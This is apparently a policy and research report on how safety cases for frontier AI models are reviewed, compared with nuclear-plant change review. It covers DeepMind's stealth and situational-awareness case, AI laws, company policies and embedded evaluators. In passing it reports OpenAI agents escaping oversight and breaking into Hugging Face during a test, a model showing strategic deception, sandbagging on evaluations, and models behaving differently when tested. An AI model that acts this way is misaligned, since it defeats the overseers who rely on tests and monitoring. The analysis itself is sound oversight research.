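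DeepMind was also vague about how long the case would remain valid. It meant the case to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months, but didn't tie this limit to any measurable result. The reviewers pointed out that developers try to improve situational awareness and planning because these abilities make a model more useful. Ordinary product development therefore weakens an argument from inability. For a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind describes monitoring that can stop the model when necessary, so the company no longer seems to rely on inability alone.

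### The comparison with employees

The first branch depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had usually worked. They could not tell whether DeepMind had done a fuller analysis and kept it private.

They also looked for counterexamples and highlighted two:

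- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

At both Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, a single harmful change got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. However, Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's outage exceeded the threshold, but DeepMind could reply that it did not significantly harm humanity. Without an agreed definition of "severe", nobody can tell whether DeepMind and the reviewers disagree about oversight or about what the word means.

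Both events were also accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. They still count against the claim, because controls that miss a mistake may miss a deliberate act too. At the least, DeepMind needed to give reasons for the claim.

The evidence about situational awareness had a similar weakness. DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers thought these works supported the idea that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately, but did not establish how much. One of the works also describes ways AI models can go wrong without any situational awareness.

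### The weight of the test results

The reviewers weighed the tests using the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio but reported their answers in words. They thought numbers would be too subjective, particularly because the tests overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
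| It does not reliably show the kind of situational awareness that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The safety case depends on one of the two weakly supported claims, that a model that fails DeepMind's tasks would also fail in real use. The reviewers thought DeepMind had only partly justified this claim. A model might fail the tasks because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. It might also do better in a real deployment, where other software supplies information and stores information from earlier sessions. DeepMind ran the model as an agent with some tools but did not test a full deployment, so the reviewers overstate slightly when they describe the bare language model as the only component tested.

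The number of tests also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks required the same insight, that the model had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each failed test doubled the odds that a model lacks the ability (an invented figure), eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tasks informative and considered two others weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

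DeepMind acknowledged that a model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would be circular to reply that a model without situational awareness would not know when to sandbag, because the tests are meant to establish that the model lacks this awareness.

Only two team members did this weighing. They found it useful because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but said the resulting ratings were "not directly useful". Another team might well rate the same tests differently.

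### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers developed three.

In the first, they argue that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests. Besides overlap and sandbagging, they point out that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Testing alone can't show this, because even if a system never failed, it would take about three billion independent trials to be 95% confident that its failure rate was that low. By the same statistics, a model that fails all of 50 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of almost 6%. DeepMind was measuring an ability, not a failure rate, so the two standards aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still a good reason to want other kinds of evidence as well.

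The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not describe who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. AI models are also harder to supervise than employees because they work faster, many copies can share the same fault, and together they can produce more than people have time to read. DeepMind had raised several of these points itself but had not resolved them.

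The third is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. DeepMind would also need to show that it controls changes between versions, protects its testing software from errors and interference, employs competent safety staff, and gives someone the authority to stop a release. Appendix B covers similar matters for US nuclear plants.

The reviewers concluded that the record did not support DeepMind's claim. They did not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, and unlike METR, they did not say whether they thought DeepMind's claim was true. They also left the detailed versions of two counter-cases out of their paper to save space, so readers cannot fully check those either.

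### A research paper or a basis for decisions

DeepMind made much of this criticism possible. Barrett and colleagues praised it for releasing the evaluations and called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying advanced AI models. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters they listed.

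If the safety case was only research, some of the criticism is misplaced, because researchers testing a new kind of argument don't need a full hazard log or a plan for shutting the model down. There is good evidence that it was only research. Google DeepMind (2025) called this approach to misalignment exploratory when it described an earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. Version 2.0 of the framework was in force when the case came out, but the reviewers worked from version 3.0, which followed in September 2025.

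But DeepMind also used the results when it assessed real models. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, it counted the stealth and situational awareness scores among its reasons for thinking the model unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. It went further in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. In the same report, it called the approach exploratory and said it had set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers' strict standard seems fairer for this use of the argument than for the original paper.

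Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, gave the approach a more formal role. Stealth and situational awareness now have their own capability level. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable without further mitigation. The tests therefore work like a screening question, and if the evidence is weak, a model that needs mitigation could go without it.

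### Publishing a case without its supporting documents

The reviewers could use the published argument to find missing steps, check the cited papers and think of counterexamples, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had never done an analysis or had done it and not published it. An employee with access to internal documents might have resolved some of their doubts in an afternoon. METR, by contrast, was able to ask Anthropic such questions.

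The reviewers recommend that developers state which decision a case supports, which model version and deployment it covers, which parts are weakest and what would invalidate it. Developers should also explain how they chose test thresholds and what they did about sandbagging. If a document must stay confidential, they should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The reviewers also want the company, not named employees, to be the author of any case that supports a deployment, because the company is responsible for the decision and individuals may find public criticism uncomfortable.

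The reviewers worried that their criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases, since a company that keeps its reasoning private will not face a public list of 20 defeaters. Unless laws or customers require all companies to publish, the more open ones are exposed to the most criticism.

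## What AI laws and company policies require a justification to show

DeepMind published its safety case by choice. Several laws, a voluntary accord and companies' own policies now set out what a developer should write down about the risks of its models. They differ in what the developer must write, what reasons it must give, who outside the company can read the evidence, and whether that reader has to reach a conclusion.

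### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. A company can show compliance by following the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance some other way.

A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model the Code covers, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. DeepMind's safety case lacked a measurable condition of this kind. The report also has to explain how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

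The AI Office can question the report, and the Commission can investigate and fine the company. But the AI Office doesn't have to agree with the justification before the model goes on sale. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them. The public may see only a summary.

KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report from autumn 2026, describes outside evaluation as something the AI Act recommends but doesn't require. The Code, however, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model unless the company searched early and found nobody suitable, or the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. A company that found no suitable evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

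The second exception lets a company skip outside tests if the new model is similar enough to one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, raise no new ways for the harm to happen, and have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. Suppose a company takes an existing model and lets it remember earlier sessions. The benchmark scores might not change, just as the replacement cooling pump seemed fine to an engineer who checked its flow but not its inlet. The company would catch the change only by asking separately what memory lets the model do. A company that hasn't looked carefully can also more easily say it knows of no relevant difference. The Code does at least require the company to justify its use of an exception in the report, so the AI Office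 can see that it skipped the outside tests and why.

In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a single document to explain how its practices align with both the EU Code and California's law. It uses "systemic" risk to cover both the European term and California's "catastrophic" risk. The processes it describes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internal use only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight.

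### State laws and bills

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report in which they summarise their risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

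SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. It also requires only summaries of assessments, whereas the EU requires a detailed justification. A summary could report a test, its result and a conclusion of low risk without explaining why the result supports the conclusion. This omission would not necessarily violate the law's ban on false or misleading statements.

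*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach. Policymakers know too little to write detailed rules, so SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen its supply of evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Verification depends on officials who can tell a good argument from a poor one, and the NRC's inspectors at San Onofre often could not do that in the time they had.

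According to *Trust but Verify*, California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows SB 53 closely and requires a published framework and a report for each new model.

Two other California bills deal with reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would gain a defence in later lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification was voluntary, but the outside body would have had to reach a decision, which is unusual among these texts. The defence would also have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as FIGG looked for the cheapest peer reviewer in Miami. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report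 misconduct by them. Such a register makes it easier to check whether an auditor is qualified, but only if it is accurate, unlike Florida's register.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into during a test. The suit is apparently not about the quality of OpenAI's documentation, since the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning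 shot" and promised stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, the assurances were like a restatement of the claim that testing was safe, because an outsider could not have discovered from them that the oversight was failing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. According to KPBS, the companies also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

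The word "or" gives companies a lot of choice. An auditor might check only that a company followed its own procedures, while an evaluator might test a model without examining the company's procedures. Haddon-Cave found after the Nimrod crash that auditors of safety cases tended to check only whether procedures had been followed. The accord is a voluntary promise, so a company that picks the less demanding option, or neither, breaks no law.

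The accord has already had some effect. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its new arrangements with outside assessors support its commitments under the accord.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now relies on periodic risk reports, in which Anthropic gives its reasoning on how large the risks from its models are and whether its precautions are adequate. In certain circumstances, the policy commits Anthropic to having these reports reviewed by outside experts without major conflicts of interest. The reviewers see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of its reasoning. Anthropic said at the time that its existing models did not require external review, so the METR reviews that followed were pilots.

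According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint Anthropic directors, may also request an external review, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR examined two sections anyway. Neither route lets the reviewer veto a model. A reviewer who disagreed would put public pressure on Anthropic, but Anthropic would still make the decision.

Anthropic also controls the thresholds in its reports. thezvi notes that the August report used more detailed definitions than before, and that the definition for novel biological weapons now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He expects AI companies to revise a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. Under 50.59, by contrast, a licensee usually needs the NRC's approval before using a less conservative method of analysis. Anthropic may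 have good reasons for its new wording, but a reviewer comparing two reports has to check whether the risk changed or only the definition.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. OpenAI said the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. But it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each stage.

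Moving the justification to the training stage is sensible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The guidelines themselves are mostly safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often models recognise a test, set thresholds above which this blocks further work, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. A live monitor should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. These precautions are reasonable, but a list of them is not yet a safety case, and the guidelines don't cover deployment, either inside the company or to customers.

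OpenAI wants developers to store records of what their agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards, which would directly help an outside reviewer. At San Onofre, the NRC could not fill gaps in a five-year-old record. An investigator of an AI incident may have a worse problem, because an agent might have changed the record.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It names two reviewers, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but says only that they "may" review or oversee a decision. Neither is an outside organisation, though the committee is further from the engineers than the advisory group.

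OpenAI has since proposed that other companies accept a similar duty. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, developers would have to show adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check, so two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a company had passed.

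### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What the developer must write | Reasons it must give | Outsiders who can read the evidence | Must they reach a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each covered model | Why the risk is acceptable, with margins and the conditions that would overturn this | The AI Office, which receives the report; outside evaluators test the model unless an exception applies | No approval needed before release |
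| California's SB 53 | A public framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | State officials receive further summaries | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Much the same | State officials | No |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | What the certifying body's plan demands | What the plan demands | The certifying body | Yes, for developers that want a certificate |
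| White House accord | No particular document in the reported pledges | None reported | An outside auditor or evaluator | None reported |
| Anthropic's policy | Periodic risk reports | How large the risks are and why | External reviewers, in certain circumstances | They assess the reasoning but cannot block a model |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Safety documentation before a frontier training run continues | Ideally, a full argument from evidence | Some assessors, under separate agreements | They report findings, and OpenAI decides |

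The EU Code, SB 53 and the reported terms of the accord have no direct equivalent to the nuclear guideline's test that another knowledgeable reviewer could draw the same conclusion. The Code comes closest, since it requires a detailed justification and separately requires model evaluations to be reproducible, so that other researchers can repeat a test and get consistent results. But the reproducibility requirement doesn't cover the judgement based on those results. Two laboratories could run DeepMind's stealth tests, get identical scores, and still disagree about whether those scores show that a model is safe to deploy.

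Anthropic's policy instead emphasizes having an actual reviewer read the reasoning, which the nuclear guideline doesn't require. Anthropic's commitment is stronger in that respect but weaker in scope, because the review is compulsory only when the policy's conditions for it apply, while the guideline covers every evaluation that a licensee writes.

### Embedded evaluators

Reviewers who work inside a company can look for evidence that never reached a report. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for assessors, among them time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November it named four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first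 phase of embedded assessments*:

| Organisation | Subject | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
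| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Of the four projects, Apollo's is the closest to reviewing a safety case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, and Apollo will list the questions it could not assess. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as an evaluator's main job.

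The terms limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on any request for more access, must approve the staff involved, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the public has no other way to examine those models. In return, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits essential. These explanations at least let readers give less weight to a conclusion when the reviewer did not see all the evidence.

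A stricter rule applies to what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is defensible as a standard of evidence because employees may be mistaken. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm something true, and Apollo may then be able to report only the refusal.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must also involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with staff show reviewers what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors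 can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Altman has therefore not kept his September promise so far, although the pilots give assessors much more access than most outside testers get.

The nonprofit SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. KPBS reports that, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on another model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this.

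Independence is a problem at Anthropic too. Its first embedded evaluators came from the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Robin Bloomfield, the safety engineer who helped create Assurance 2.0, thinks that people with enough expertise will probably have met before. Bavaria's building rules would bar a reviewer whose impartiality was in doubt, which is easier in a profession where many more people are qualified.

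### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees is useful only if they feel free to talk. Around early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined OpenAI's records of the attack.

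Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he added that talking to METR had been his job. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

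OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It first said that an investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It later told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, the company said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

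Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation and the researchers say they have not seen the specific accusations. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, and outside review would be harder to arrange if it couldn't. But employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all such conversations, even if the dismissals were justified. The three researchers warned of this effect on their former colleagues.

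Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR, but that work continued, as METR was among the four organisations OpenAI named in November. All three still criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Under those terms, an employee in Korbak's old position would need OpenAI's prior approval to speak freely to Apollo.

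## Which conditions of engineering review hold for AI deployment

Laws and company policies can require an AI developer to give reasons, but a reviewer also needs something to judge those reasons against. An engineer reviewing a change to a nuclear plant can rely on arrangements that took decades to build. Few of them exist for AI:

| Condition | US nuclear plants | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline to compare with | The safety analysis report that supports the licence | Documents about earlier models, which no regulator has approved |
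| Agreed acceptance limits | Limits on radiation dose, pressure and so on | Thresholds that each company sets for itself |
| Approved methods | Calculation methods that the NRC has accepted for stated uses | No equivalent |
| Enough qualified reviewers | Plant staff and NRC specialists, though the NRC is losing experienced people | Government institutes and a few small organisations |
| Access to evidence | NRC inspectors can see the licensee's records | Mostly what the company agrees to show |
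| Time before the decision | A change that needs a licence amendment has to wait for it | Often days or weeks, and the release rarely has to wait |
| Evidence that stays valid | Usually until someone alters the plant | Until the next model, or until someone gives this one better tools |

### Baselines, limits and methods

The 50.59 criteria concern how much a change adds to a risk that the NRC has already accepted. An engineer who replaces a pump can list what stays the same, such as the tank, pipes and power supply, but a developer that trains a new model can't do this with confidence, because training may alter any of the model's behaviour. Comparing versions is more useful when the developer keeps the model and changes only its tools or filters. Even then, a "minimal" increase is reassuring only if the original risk was acceptable, and so far AI developers have mostly judged that for themselves.

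AI lacks risk limits partly because it has no established industry standards. Engineers in other fields use such standards to work out what each part of a system has to achieve, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* counts their absence among the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases. Extreme harms make limits even harder to set. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If they treat human extinction as infinitely severe, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, and no precaution could bring it below a limit. UK safety regulation offers an alternative by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the responsible organisation to stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, the company that wants to release the model would usually be the one weighing those costs.

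Approved methods would be hard to maintain even if a regulator existed to approve them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. The same test could therefore be reliable for last year's model and unreliable for this year's.

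### Reviewers, access and time

Outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They have a fraction of the developer's staff, tools and computing power. More funding would narrow that gap, but assessors would still depend on the companies' goodwill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one interviewee says that because access is voluntary, testers "have to stay on their good side".

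Some of the evidence is also dangerous to share. A full record of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could itself help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to handle such evidence in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They would sort safety claims into three tiers:

- Public: anyone can get the prompts, code and scoring rules and rerun the test. The paper can make its claim at full strength.
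- Controlled: a confidential panel or approved auditors see the material, and the public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions. The claim is strong but qualified.
- Restricted: no outsider can see the material. The paper may mention the claim as context, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

The restriction on the last tier is the most useful part of the proposal, because a company could keep its evidence secret only if it made a weaker claim. Reviewers would check whether the chosen tier was justified, to stop companies from exaggerating the need for secrecy. The proposal's weakness is that a conference can reject a paper but can't stop a release, and companies usually publish their risk reports themselves.

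Vishwarupe and colleagues also point out that in AI, higher-stakes results tend to come with less disclosure, the reverse of the usual practice. Researchers who report a score on an ordinary benchmark often release enough for others to repeat the test, while a company that reports finding no dangerous help with weapons from its model may publish only a few paragraphs. Under nuclear guidance, justifications should be fuller when the stakes are higher. Secrecy explains part of the difference, but a company can describe its scoring rules or explain why it chose a threshold without revealing anything hazardous.

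### Evidence that goes out of date

The calculation for a cooling pump remains valid until someone alters the pump or its surroundings. Evidence about an AI model can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because its abilities also depend on its scaffolding. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that on CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents try to reproduce published research, switching scaffolds substantially raised one Claude Opus model's accuracy and lowered another's. A reviewer therefore can't correct for better scaffolds by adding a fixed amount to every score.

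DeepMind's four-month limit on its safety case was a sensible response, but a date is a crude substitute for specifying what would invalidate the case. A developer could instead state that its justification lapses if a new scaffold raises the model's score on a named test above a given level. Anyone with access to the model could then check whether the justification still held.

### Repeating an AI evaluation

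In one respect AI is much better placed than nuclear power. Nobody can rerun a reactor accident a thousand times to see how often the emergency pumps fail. A developer can run a model a thousand times, log every step and give identical copies to several reviewers. It can also be cheap. *Every Eval Ever* describes a shared collection of more than 200,000 test results and estimates that repeating the runs behind them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a few dollars per result. (Long tasks in which a model acts as an agent cost far more.)

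The same paper describes an attempt to repeat published results. The researchers ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation framework, and compared the scores question by question with HELM's official records. Most of the notable mismatches had traceable causes:

- In one benchmark, the two sets of runs had used different questions, because newer data-processing software had changed the order of the rows from which the same recipe picked its examples.
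- In another, one model's official answers were blank and had scored zero. The new run produced real answers and slightly higher scores.
- In a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. The researchers put the rest down to randomness in the models' answers.

Some smaller differences remained unexplained. Still, this is closer agreement than the teams in the European ammonia exercise reached, even with shared assumptions.

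Randomness matters more when a model carries out long tasks, since one early choice can send it down a different path. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs of each of six combinations of model and scaffold on a set of programming tasks. The results varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should in theory give the same output every time. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which draws on that study, it takes about 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 percentage points and about 36 to detect a difference of 1. Both figures fit the usual statistical rule:

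runs needed ≈ 36 ÷ (difference in percentage points)²

By this rule, detecting a half-point difference would take about 144 runs. Small differences can matter for safety decisions, as when Claude Opus 4.6 scored just above Anthropic's cutoff on a set of research tasks. That was a different test with its own amount of randomness, but a reviewer would want to know how many runs produced the score.

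The choice of scaffold can also change which model looks most capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. The reliability score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a test of web browsing, though the lower score had a wide uncertainty range (0.004 to 0.577). Two reviewers who each built their own scaffold could therefore disagree about which of two models is riskier, even if neither made a mistake.

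In the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise by an international network of government institutes, bodies from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two models on two sets of hacking tasks. They started from the same settings, then varied them to see what mattered. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the choice of task set mattered most and that doubling the limit on how much text a model could process made almost no difference. But on one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 39 in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 45. Two reviewers who ran each task once could therefore get similar totals and still disagree about many individual tasks.

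The institutes' shared setup also carried a risk found in structural checks, that separate reviewers repeat the same error. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. If every institute uses the same faulty environment, they can all agree on a score that is too low, which is dangerous when the score is used to argue that a model lacks an ability.

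The exercise also shows why a reviewer needs the full record. According to the summary, raising the temperature hurt Model F and left Model E largely unaffected. The full report by Seah and colleagues gives the opposite result, in both the statistical analysis and the section on temperature. The summary presumably has the labels swapped, and a reader with only the summary could not have noticed.

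Missing details are the most common obstacle. In the *Every Eval Ever* collection, 98% of the records don't identify the service or software that ran the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. All three companies' reports had gaps, but each company included useful details that the others lacked, so each could improve its reports by including the details the others provide.

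Few companies promise to let outsiders repeat their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 25% on this point because OpenAI's framework commits the company to working with outside evaluators only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing. That rating predates OpenAI's embedded assessments. None of the studies cited here involved an outside team repeating a company's tests for dangerous abilities, so they are only indirect evidence of how reproducible those tests are.

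### What safety engineers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, researchers in safety engineering and law at the University of York note that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in other industries. This reasoning works only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind that record, and the York researchers think much of the AI work has left out essential parts of those methods.

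AI safety arguments mainly omit what happens before and after release. A traditional safety case starts during design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers keep a log of hazards, record what they did about each one, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. An aircraft engine is safe because of many design decisions, and firing birds into it is one of several checks on them. AI developers more often argue that a model is safe because they tested the finished product and found nothing wrong.

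The York researchers also find missing steps in the arguments. One published sketch cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. This resembles a 50.59 answer that contains only a conclusion and a reference.

These criticisms are fair, but AI developers can't simply copy the aircraft industry. An engine designer can calculate the effect of a thicker blade, while an AI developer often can't predict the effect of a change in training. The York researchers themselves expect many quantitative methods to transfer poorly. In one of their examples, a developer can't remove all weapons-related knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this method is imperfect, the developer then trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A later reviewer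 could learn from a record of these decisions what each safeguard is for, but not how well it works.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which ask for safety documentation during training, go some way towards meeting the criticism.

### The objection that a rule would reward paperwork

Some AI safety researchers doubt that better safety cases are worth pursuing. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A reproducibility rule could make this harm worse. If the test is whether a second reader would agree, an author can pass by leaving out awkward facts. Companies could then gain more by hiring good writers than by testing carefully.

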